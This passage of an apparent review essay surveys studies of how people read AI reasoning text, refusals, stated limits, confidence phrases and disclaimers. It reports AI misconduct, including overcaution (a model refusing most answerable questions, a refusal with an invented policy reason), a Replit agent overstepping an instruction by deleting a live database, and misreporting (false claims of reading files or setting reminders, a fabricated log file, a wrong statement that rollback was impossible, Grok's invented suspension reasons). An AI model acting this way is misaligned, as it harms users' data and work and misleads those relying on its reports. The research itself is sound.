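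More basically, deleting a sentence may not test what readers look for. In one question, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60 percent of that price. The model works out a total of $64 and then writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose the line where the model calculates the discounted price. The right answer was the opening words of the text, "Okay, let's see", because without them the model went straight on to state the total. Someone who reads the text as an argument has no reason to choose those words, because they have nothing to do with glasses or prices.

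Levy and colleagues would reply that this is the problem, because the model's text follows different rules from human discussion and readers don't know it. That is a fair reply to anyone who reads reasoning text as a record. The paper prints four questions on which most participants chose the same wrong answer. The right answer is a filler remark of this kind in two of them and a fact from the problem in the other two, so filler can't account for every mistake.

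The deletion method has other limits:

- The researchers made the model choose its most probable next token every time. If "Wait" had a probability of 0.51 and "Therefore" 0.49, a very small effect could have reversed the order and changed the whole sentence. The test would count this as a cause, just as it would a sentence that the target could not do without.
- A fact that appears twice can survive the deletion of one copy. The discount on the glasses is in the original problem and in two lines of the reasoning, so deleting one of those lines might change nothing even if the model used the discount.
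- The sentence just before the target could never be an option, because the model would have written that sentence again in place of the target. Readers might have done better on these close links.

Researchers could address the first of these limits by generating the target sentence many times with and without each earlier sentence and measuring how much the target sentence's probability changes. They could also use harder problems, since both models may have been able to solve these without writing much down. Later steps might depend more on earlier calculations when a model needs to write those calculations out.

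The experiment gives good reason to think that people can't tell, just by reading, which sentences led to which in these two models' reasoning about simple arithmetic. They may still be able to follow the argument or find a mistake in a sum.

### Do readers notice flaws?

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in a model's reasoning. They showed each of 800 people recruited online one picture with a short text, a model's judgment on whether the behaviour described was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning had no known flaws. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or inserted a detail that wasn't in the picture or text. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in the hedged version and "definitely" in the confident one. Participants said whether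 the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the judgment, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement (1–7) | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known flaw | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
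| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 15 percent of people reported an error even when the researchers knew of none. A missing step raised that rate by only 24 points, while a contradiction raised it by more than 50. Missing steps are probably hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. They may not always be faults, since people leave out what seems obvious when they talk, and a reader may fill the gap without thinking. But readers' difficulty in noticing omissions matters for the hint experiments, because an unmentioned hint is also an omission. It should be even harder to notice than a gap in the logic, since the remaining steps may fit together perfectly.

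Park and colleagues conclude that people "often equate trust with outcome agreement regardless of flaws". Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82). People who missed a flaw trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who saw reasoning without one (3.23), while those who noticed a flaw trusted it much less (1.99). But the results don't suggest blind trust, since average trust was below the midpoint of the scale in every group and was lower for every kind of flaw. The experiment also can't show that noticing a flaw caused the lower trust, because the researchers couldn't assign people to notice it, and people who already distrust AI may be quicker to report an error.

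Tone had a modest effect. With hedged reasoning, 50.4 percent of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0 percent for neutral wording and 40.5 percent for confident wording. Park and colleagues take this to mean that confident language suppresses scrutiny. However, these rates seem to include the reasoning without known flaws, since they average about 46 percent, while the rates for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone average 58 percent. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms, because people were less willing to report an error when the text sounded confident. The effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also led people to miss some real flaws.

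Tone made no clear difference to agreement or trust. But in Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions, people agreed less with answers that began with a first-person hedge. People may take "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer as a comment on the answer, and pass over "might" and "perhaps" in the middle of an argument. This is only a guess, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, including subject matter.

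### Does displayed reasoning lead people to accept wrong answers?

Lack and colleagues argue that displayed reasoning encourages people to defer to an assistant. In their account, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make the assistant seem able to reason. People don't defer to everyone who can reason, but users who also believe that computers are more objective or better informed than they are may let the assistant's reasons replace their own judgment. Lack and colleagues therefore want designers to stop presenting reasoning to users as an explanation, and to limit it in high-stakes settings such as medicine. They support their argument with earlier research, much of it on older medical software, and report no new data. They acknowledge that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

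Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested something close to this argument in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They chose mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, and recruited high-school graduates who would understand the vocabulary but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a small bonus for each one they judged correctly.

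Five groups of about 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answer.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

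false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct.

Based on its percentages, the group that saw only answers accepted about 110 of them, of which 52 (47.3 percent) were wrong. The table below adds the gap between each group's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | False trust |
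|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust, although they write that reasoning text and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. In a footnote, they attribute this result to participants' limited knowledge, which left them unable to judge an answer without an explanation. But the researchers assigned people to the five groups at random, so knowledge should have been about equally limited in each. If people with little knowledge judge answers better when they see reasoning, the reasoning is helping them.

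The abstract also calls reasoning text "persuasive but not informative". Yet people who saw it accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer (54.0 and 54.2 percent), and they accepted right answers more often (75.0 and 60.4 percent). They accepted right answers 21 points more often than wrong ones. The gap was the same in the group that saw arguments on both sides, which Palod and colleagues describe as the only condition that really helped.

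None of these differences is very reliable. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, and probably more because each person made four judgments. The data can't show that arguments on both sides work better than reasoning text, or that reasoning text is harmless. People in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers, so none of the explanations protected them much.

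False trust also depends on how often the assistant is right, so the study's figures are hard to apply to everyday use. When half the answers are wrong, as in the study, a person who accepts every answer has a false trust of 50 percent. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the reasoning-text group, false trust would be about 7 percent. Palod and colleagues chose the even split because mistakes would otherwise be too rare to study.

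After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided arguments, 64.0 percent of the summaries and 56.5 percent of the reasoning texts, even though a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the AI reached its answer. Participants may have been judging whether the text helped them understand the solution, and a tidy argument is usually easier to follow than pages of raw reasoning.

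People who found the reasoning text helpful judged the answer correct 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for those who didn't. They rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so the difference doesn't show that helpful text persuades people; they may have called the text helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

### Thinking that plays no part in the answer

Some displayed "thinking" contains only statements of intent, with no reasoning steps. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, asked 234 Americans to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. For five seconds before the reply, one group saw a thinking panel in which the chatbot said it aimed to be supportive and non-judgmental. Another group saw a panel about relying on evidence and expert guidance, and a third saw no panel.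 The researchers used the same prompt to generate the advice for all three groups and a separate one to generate the panels, so the panels were unfaithful by design, meaning they did not help produce the advice.

The panels still changed what people thought of the chatbot. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group that saw the expert panel rated its understanding and trustworthiness at 71.6, compared with 61.7 for the group without a panel. The supportive panel raised ratings of emotional responsiveness from 35.2 to 49.1. Neither panel significantly affected how competent the chatbot seemed or whether people wanted to use it again. The study did not measure whether people followed the chatbot's advice.

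Part of the effect may come from the wait. The group without a panel also had no five-second pause, and several people in the other groups said they liked the chatbot taking its time. The wording must have mattered too, because the two panels lasted equally long and the supportive one produced significantly higher ratings of emotional responsiveness than the expert one.

People read the same display differently. Of those who saw the supportive panel, one said the chatbot "seemed like it was considering my situation carefully", another found its sympathy fake, and a third was irritated by the delay. A fourth expected a more personal answer because of the panel and was disappointed by the advice. This group's ratings of emotional responsiveness had a standard deviation of about 30 points, close to the 29 or so that ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have. Some of that variation must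 come from the different problems people brought and the different advice they received. The panel moved the average rating by 14 points, but people who saw it still disagreed widely about the chatbot.

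## How people read statements about limits

"I can't help with that" could refer to a missing ability, a company rule or a gap in knowledge, and each calls for a different response. Such a statement may still seem safer to believe than displayed reasoning, because people who admit they can't do something usually mean it.

### Four statements that can sound alike

Suppose a tenant sends an assistant a link to her rental agreement and asks how much notice she has to give before moving out. She might see any of these replies:

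| Reply | What it means if it is true | What she should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm unable to open that link" | The software has no way of opening the page, or it tried and failed | Paste in the text |
| "I'm not allowed to advise on contracts" | A company rule forbids an answer that the model could otherwise generate | Read the agreement herself or ask an advice service |
| "I don't know how much notice you have to give" | The information available to the model doesn't settle the question | Look for what is missing, such as a second page or the local law |
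| "One month", above a standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes | Any reply could be wrong, and nothing singles out this one | Check the clause before giving notice |

If the tenant takes "I'm not allowed to" for a technical fault, she may paste in the whole agreement and get the same refusal. If she thinks "I'm unable to open that link" means the agreement itself is unclear, she may pay a lawyer to answer a question that one clause settles. The most serious mistake is probably to treat "I don't know" as reluctance and press for an answer, because the model may then generate a guess.

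Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, use the term "repair literacy" for the skill of diagnosing an assistant's failures and recovering from them. They studied a year of ChatGPT messages from 36 American undergraduates and argue that students develop this skill through practice, without formal teaching. For instance, a user who realizes that a chatbot has "forgotten" earlier messages can supply the details again. But users can learn the right response through practice only if they can tell what went wrong, and their main evidence is often the assistant's own account of the problem.

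### How people react to refusals

The studies below show how easy it is to confuse the four kinds of limit. They can't show directly whether users tell them apart, because they did not ask people which kind they thought a statement described.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* describes an experiment in which 599 people each rated 18 replies from a system that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. The refusals read "I'm unable to answer that question." Some participants also saw a reason, either that the system had too little relevant information or that its information conflicted. Both are reasons to say "I don't know", but the researchers worded the refusals as inability. Participants who saw no reason could not tell whether the system lacked a tool, a permission or the facts.

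People were most satisfied with correct answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. This doesn't mean that users would rather be wrong than go without an answer, because a false answer in an experiment has no consequences for the participant. A tenant about to give notice might well prefer the refusal. Giving a reason raised satisfaction when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. People with a strong need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity, viewed the systems that refused less favorably.

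Participants rated answers from systems that sometimes refused to answer as no more accurate than answers from the system that always answered. They didn't seem to treat refusals as a sign that a system's other answers were reliable. They may have been right, because the systems that refused some questions also gave false answers to others.

Frequent refusal does not make a system's statements about its limits accurate. The paper cites a test by Bang and colleagues in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers when it answered, but refused 57 percent of the answerable questions.

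### Stated limits in real conversations

To check whether an assistant describes its limits correctly, researchers need to know what it can do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) used conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its published code shows that it could only receive and produce text. It couldn't open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

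O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 conversations about Python programming and found 450 in which the user asked for something the assistant lacked the ability to do. A text search found an explicit statement of the limit, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access to", in 138 of these (31 percent). The search missed indirect admissions, so the assistant probably acknowledged the limit more often than this. The table compares the four most common kinds of request. Its last column counts internet addresses, which correspond only roughly to individual users.

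| What the user asked for | Conversations with an explicit "I can't" | Addresses with the same kind of request in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Images or other non-text output | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |
| Running code | 35.7% | 7 of 70 |
| Calculations | 25.9% | 7 of 77 |
| Reading web pages | 25.3% | 26 of 144 |

In a text-only chat, users can easily see that the assistant has failed to produce an image, but a summary of a web page it never read can look normal. In one conversation the assistant claimed to have reviewed a file on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In another it confirmed that it had set a reminder for a phone call, and a user who believed that would have missed the call.

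O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people stop asking for images because the failure is obvious, but keep asking the assistant to read web pages because nothing clearly shows them that it can't. They also suggest that people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the assistant altogether, and the logs can't distinguish between the two explanations.

When the assistant stated a limit, some users accepted it and worked around it. Told that it couldn't browse the internet, they pasted in the text they wanted it to read. Others insisted, and this sometimes worked. One user asked for a probability, and the assistant replied that it couldn't run the code and that working out the answer by hand would be too complex. When the user asked for an approximation, it gave one. An experience like this could reasonably teach someone that "I can't" is negotiable. But another user asked several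 times for the contents of a log file, and the assistant, after first replying that it had no access to such files, made up an example file and the output of a program reading it. Insisting can get a user past an unnecessary refusal, but it can also lead the assistant to make up an answer after it has correctly stated a limit.

Assistants can also confuse one kind of limit with another. One user asked for data from a website, and the assistant refused, saying that collecting it was unethical and against OpenAI's policies. The assistant had no internet access, so it couldn't have collected the data under any policy. A user who believed the refusal might have argued that the purpose was legitimate, when pasting in the page would have helped more.

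These models are old, and many current assistants can search the web and run code. Abilities now vary between products with similar interfaces, which makes some statements about limits harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues note that OpenAI first offered a tool for running Python with GPT-4 as an option for paying subscribers in 2023 and only later switched it on by default. While the tool was optional, "I can't run code" could be true for one user and false for another, even if both understood the sentence the same way.

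### How well models predict their own success

An assistant may have every tool a task needs and still fail. In a Carnegie Mellon study published in 2025, Cash, Oppenheimer and two colleagues asked people and four chatbots how well they expected to do on a set of questions, and then how well they thought they had done. The questions covered trivia, American football results, the Academy Awards and hand-drawn sketches. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, reports that both people and chatbots tended to overestimate how well they would do. People adjusted their estimates afterwards. Cash said that someone who predicted 18 right answers and got 15 would typically then estimate about 16. The chatbots did not adjust and, if anything, became more overconfident.

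Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14. This was an extreme case, since ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5, about as many as people did. The researchers collected the data over two years, so the chatbots they tested were well behind today's.

Overconfident estimates can still be useful. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) notes that the chatbots in the Carnegie Mellon study were generally at least as good as people at separating the questions they would get right from the ones they would get wrong. Cash told Bittel that when a chatbot reports low confidence, users should take this as a good sign that they can't trust its answer.

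Barkan and colleagues asked models from three companies to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they couldn't.

They then tested whether models learn from failure within a conversation. A model received nine offers of paid work in a row, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average and perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptances to about half by the fifth offer and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often and made roughly nothing. Even after failing at half of the tasks, every model predicted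 that it would succeed more often than not. So when a user has just watched an assistant fail twice, its next "Yes, I can do that" may not fully account for those failures.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder programming tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code. Another copy, which could read the files but not run the tests, estimated the chance that the code worked.

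| Model | Average estimate after seeing the code | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell success from failure. The chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure fell from 0.62 before the work began to 0.58 afterwards for GPT, and it also fell for the other two models. With only 100 tasks, none of these drops is statistically reliable. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code makes the model more confident. In one case, an estimate rose from 45 to 82 percent after the model saw code that then failed.

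Asking the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate made them less overconfident. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount whether the code worked or not (11 and 12 points), so they were no better at indicating which code to check. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further when the code was faulty, which is more useful, but these differences could be due to chance.

Agreement between the models did not indicate accuracy here. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure for 87 percent of the tasks, but only 13 percent of these shared predictions were correct. This standard may be strict, since each model was predicting its own result and a shared prediction was presumably correct only if all three results matched it. Still, a user who took the models' agreement as confirmation would usually have been misled.

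These experiments concern skill, and models may do no better at predicting refusals. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, asked models to predict properties of their own responses, including whether they would refuse a question or find it difficult. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better. This is compatible with Naphade and colleagues' finding that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, since those predictions may still be poor.

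A company can give a model an accurate list of the tools connected to it, but no such list exists for the bugs it can fix. A model that overrates its programming ability could therefore still be right about whether it can open a file. Without a list of its tools, a model has little basis for describing the system around it. Two widely reported incidents in 2025 involved such descriptions.

### Replit and the rollback

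In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a programming agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite an instruction to make no changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. LatestLY quotes him as writing that the agent had called it "impossible in this case" because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data.

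The Stack quotes a description of the rollback feature that includes "any database changes", so correct information about it seems to have existed. Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. He would have seen the same words in either case. Some people believed the answer, and Analytics India Magazine reported as fact that the deletion was irreversible.

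Lemkin could respond sensibly without knowing why the agent was wrong. Even if he had thought the agent was 90 percent likely to be right, a 10 percent chance of recovering months of work would have justified trying the rollback, as long as he first saved anything it might overwrite. A user can believe a statement about a limit and still test it, and testing makes most sense when an attempt takes little effort and giving up would mean a large loss.

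Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known better how such systems behave. But challenging it in the chat may not be enough, because in the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues studied, assistants sometimes changed their answers under pressure even though their abilities hadn't changed. Trying the rollback gave Lemkin evidence that didn't depend on the agent's word.

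The same caution applies to the agent's account of the deletion. It wrote to Lemkin that it had panicked and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The deletion did happen, but the agent also generated this explanation after the event, and its claim that it panicked has no better support than its claim about the rollback.

### Grok and its suspension

Also in 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of its built-in chatbot, Grok. There was no official explanation at first, so users asked Grok why. According to VICE, it replied that it had been suspended for posts accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and gave "hate speech" as the specific reason. PC Gamer also reports the claim about Gaza. Futurism's *Grok Me This* reports other answers, in which Grok blamed a glitch that had produced inappropriate posts or said that "earlier incidents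 in July" had contributed.

Elon Musk, who owns X, called the suspension a "dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". He was probably right about Grok, though he had an interest in playing the matter down and didn't give the actual reason for the suspension. The decision to suspend an account is made outside the model, which can report the reason only if someone supplies it or if it finds a reliable source. Grok's explanations may have been only plausible continuations of the question, perhaps influenced by what people were already posting about the suspension.

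The number of users who believed Grok is unknown. Its answers were public, so reporters could compare them and notice that they conflicted. In a private chat, each user would have seen only one version, so users who trusted the chatbot equally could have formed different beliefs about what had happened. A user can ask again in a new conversation. Conflicting answers are a good reason to doubt all of them, but matching answers would prove little, because a model can repeat the same guess.

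The tenant faces a milder version of this problem when she reads "I'm not allowed to advise on contracts". The company may have such a rule, or the model may have generated a familiar-sounding reason for declining. If the difference matters to her, she can look for the company's published policy.

### Standing notices

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 150. If every answer carries the same notice, it doesn't help the user choose which ones to check, and the user will find about 15 mistakes. If a warning appears on only 150 answers, 60 of them wrong, checking those will find 60. But the other 40 mistakes carry no warning, and users may take its absence as a guarantee. A notice on every answer avoids that problem and may still remind people who expect perfection that mistakes happen.

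Whether it does so in practice is hard to judge from *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small exploratory survey. Its 52 participants, most of them highly educated, gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end in ordinary or bold type, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion.

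The influence ratings averaged 3.40 for the bold disclaimer, 3.26 for the banner, 3.23 for ordinary type and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. People can't have been influenced by a sentence that wasn't there, so the question must have measured something else. Some participants may have rated the paragraph's general tone, or chosen the middle of the scale because the question made no sense. Even the bold disclaimer averaged only 0.28 points more than no disclaimer, less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and the differences between placements were not statistically significant.

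Todkar also sees signs of "banner blindness", a habit of ignoring familiar notices, because the AI paragraphs averaged 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. That gap is far too small to support this. If the survey spread the placements evenly, the banner's average comes from about 38 ratings and has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points.

Trust was fairly high overall, at 3.94, and Todkar concludes that the AI disclaimers did not substantially reduce it. His evidence is that average trust in the AI paragraphs was 3.84, above the middle of the scale. But trust could still have been higher without the disclaimers, and testing that requires comparing the same paragraph with and without one. Participants may also have read the AI disclaimer, which described the text as "general information about AI systems", as a publisher's note rather than an assistant's statement about itself.

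In response to the survey's open questions, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident in the information because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. With so few people, this shows only that some users read the disclaimer this way. Their reading is understandable, because a person who volunteers that they might be wrong has often thought about the particular case, but a standing notice appears without any such thought. Readers may be right that the company is being open about mistakes in general, but that gives them no reason to trust the particular answer the notice accompanies.

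## How shared readings form and change

Two users who have never met may read "I'm fairly sure" the same way. Both know the phrase from talking to other people, and both may have found out whether the assistant was right when it used the phrase. They may also have worked out its meaning in conversation with the assistant, or picked up an idea of how such systems work from a company, a newspaper or a friend. Any of these can make their readings more alike, but not all of them depend on how often the assistant is right.

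### A signalling game

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis used signalling games to explain how a signal can acquire a meaning without prior agreement. In a version with two messages, an assistant has a right or wrong answer and sends "sure" or "not sure". The reader sees only the message and either uses the answer or looks it up. Using a right answer earns a point, using a wrong one loses a point, and looking it up earns nothing. The table shows what happens when seven answers in ten are right and all readers follow the same rule.

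| What the assistant sends | What every reader does | Points from ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" when right, "not sure" when wrong | Uses "sure" answers, looks up the others | 7 |
| "Not sure" when right, "sure" when wrong | Uses "not sure" answers, looks up the others | 7 |
| "Not sure" when right, "sure" when wrong | Uses "sure" answers, looks up the others | −3 |
| "Sure" every time | Uses every answer | 4 |

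The readers agree fully in every row, yet their scores range from −3 to 7. The two rows that score 7 illustrate Lewis's point that either word can have either meaning, as long as both sides use it the same way. Where the score is −3, the readers agree with one another about what the words mean, but not with the assistant.

When the assistant always says "sure", the word carries no information, so the chance that an answer is right is 70 percent both before and after the reader sees it. This arrangement can still last, because a reader who started looking up "sure" answers would lose four points. The readers might even all believe that "sure" means 95 percent, and no one could tell from their behaviour that they were wrong.

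Real assistants fall in between. If an assistant is right 70 percent of the time, and says "sure" with 90 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones, then an answer marked "sure" has a 78 percent chance of being right. In Lewis's games, both sides want the same outcome and can adjust to reach it. But an assistant's use of a phrase may not change until its developer changes the model or its instructions, so readers do most of the adjusting.

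### Habits from human conversation

People come to an assistant with years of practice at interpreting other people's hedges. In *REL-A.I.*, described earlier, players decided whether to rely on the opening words of a reply. *Relying on the Unreliable*, by some of the same researchers, used a similar game with 25 people and obscure capital cities. Before getting any feedback, participants relied on confident phrases nearly 90 percent of the time and on hedged ones about 10 percent. They treated plain statements, such as "The answer is", much like openly confident ones, relying on them nearly 90 percent of the time too.

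Trusting an answer more when it comes without a hedge is sensible with people, who usually mention serious doubts. It worked less well with nine models that researchers tested in 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the models were asked exam questions in the ordinary way, only about 5 percent of their answers expressed any confidence or doubt. Since the models hardly ever hedged, the lack of a hedge was weak evidence that an answer was right.

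Special prompts produced more such phrases. With these prompts, confidently worded answers were right 53 percent of the time and hedged answers 32 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The wording was somewhat informative, but someone who relied on every confident answer would have been wrong almost half the time. Newer models would presumably do better on these questions, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

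Some people have expectations about how chatbots talk that don't carry over from human conversation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people manipulative chatbot replies alongside neutral ones. Participants readily objected to an overconfident tone, but often accepted flattery and wordiness as normal for a chatbot. Such expectations could eventually change how people read hedges too.

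### Learning from right and wrong answers

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn how an AI's stated confidence relates to its accuracy. Each of 200 participants watched 50 short animations of coloured dots. After each one, an AI named the most common colour and gave its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the percentage was the only clue to whether the AI was right.

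The AI was right half the time for every group, but its confidence scale varied between groups. On the standard scale, right answers came with high percentages and wrong ones with low. Other groups saw the same pattern shifted up (overconfident), shifted down (underconfident) or reversed.

| Scale | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
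| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula that uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p:

log-odds of perceived accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

Here *b* is a person's baseline trust and *w* is their sensitivity to the AI's stated confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to the gap between the person's expectation and the outcome. The estimated starting values averaged 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*, so a typical participant began by expecting the AI to be right about 65 percent of the time when it reported 50 percent confidence. Starting sensitivity varied widely between people.

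With those values, the person reads a stated 80 percent as 83 percent. If that answer is wrong and their learning rate is 0.18 for both *b* and *w*, their reading of 80 percent falls to 75 percent, while their reading of a stated 20 percent rises from 41 to 45 percent. After a confident mistake, the person treats the stated numbers as less informative, so their readings of high and low figures move closer together.

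The same feedback led people to different readings. On the reversed scale, 44 percent of people were still at 60 percent accuracy or below in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15 percent on each of the other scales. Both the people who learned the reversed scale and those who didn't began by assuming that higher numbers meant more accurate answers. The learners came to treat higher numbers as a sign of less accurate answers, while the others came to more or less ignore the numbers.

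The experiment also made learning unusually easy. Confidence scores differed so much between right and wrong answers that an ideal observer could have used them to judge 97 percent of the answers correctly. Real assistants' confidence is a much less reliable sign of whether an answer is right, and users often don't find out whether it was.

Three further groups of 25 people in *Relying on the Unreliable* learned from phrases instead of numbers. They played 50 rounds against an assistant called Marvin, with the same points as in the signalling game, and half of Marvin's answers were wrong. For one group, confident phrases always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones. These players relied on confident phrases 94 percent of the time and on hedges 7 percent of the time in the early rounds. After 20 rounds, the figures were 99 percent and nearly 1 percent. The players' behaviour converged,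 although the game did not measure what probability they attached to the phrases. The researchers dropped the worst-performing 20 percent of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with confident wording during the first 20 rounds and then used confident and hedged wording correctly. The paper calls these players over-reliant because they relied on 81 percent of the confident answers in those rounds, of which only 66 percent were right. But when gains and losses are equal, relying on an answer is the better choice whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The percentages imply that 15 of the 20 answers had confident wording and 10 of those were right. Someone who relied on all 15 and on none of the hedged answers would have made the better choice in 75 percent of the rounds. The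 players did so in 76 percent, which is about as well as they could have done by following the wording.

More worryingly, in the 30 later rounds where Marvin used its phrases correctly, these players made the right choice 86 percent of the time, while a third group, which had seen five right answers with hedges, recovered to 98 percent. The difference may be because people who wrongly accept a hedged answer lose a point at once, while people who needlessly look up a confident answer see no loss.

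The overconfident mistakes also affected how players treated hedges. They relied on hedged answers 9 percent of the time, although all of them were wrong. The paper compares this with 3 percent in its control setting, but that figure fits the group with the well-calibrated Marvin better. The difference is small, but it fits Li and Steyvers's formula, in which a confident mistake raises the reading of low confidence, and the finding in *REL-A.I.* that reliance on a phrase depends on which other phrases an agent uses.

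Li and Steyvers's participants coped well with an AI that overstated every confidence number by a regular amount, which a person could learn to subtract. But no amount of practice would have taught players to tell Marvin's five mistakes from its right answers, because it used the same phrases for both.

Experience outside the laboratory seems to teach users a general caution. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some participants said they checked answers because AI had given them wrong ones before, and many treated displayed uncertainty as a cue to check rather than as an exact measure. Users can share this caution without having learned how reliable an answer is when it contains a particular phrase.

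### Adjusting within a conversation

People who talk to each other also work out meanings as they go. In this process, which psychologists call grounding, each partner looks for signs that the other has understood well enough to continue. If one person says "the pink one" and the other asks "which pink one?", they may settle on "the spiral" and use it from then on. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) calls these temporary agreements "conceptual pacts". They are specific to the partners who made them, so using the same expression with someone else can cause confusion.

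*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether people and an AI form pacts of this kind. After a practice round, forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. One partner saw a pattern of four pieces and gave instructions, and the other had to find those pieces among 24 similar ones. The same pieces came up in every puzzle, so the pairs had a reason to develop short names for them. In half the pairs, the partner giving instructions could see the other's board.

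The people adapted to GPT-4.1 more than it adapted to them. The model referred to pieces by numbers such as "ID 10", which its software needed to move them, and some people began writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". The model kept repeating long descriptions like "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when a shorter name would have been enough. The evidence for convergence is modest, since the increase in people's use of ID numbers was not statistically significant and the number of names that both partners used fell over the puzzles.

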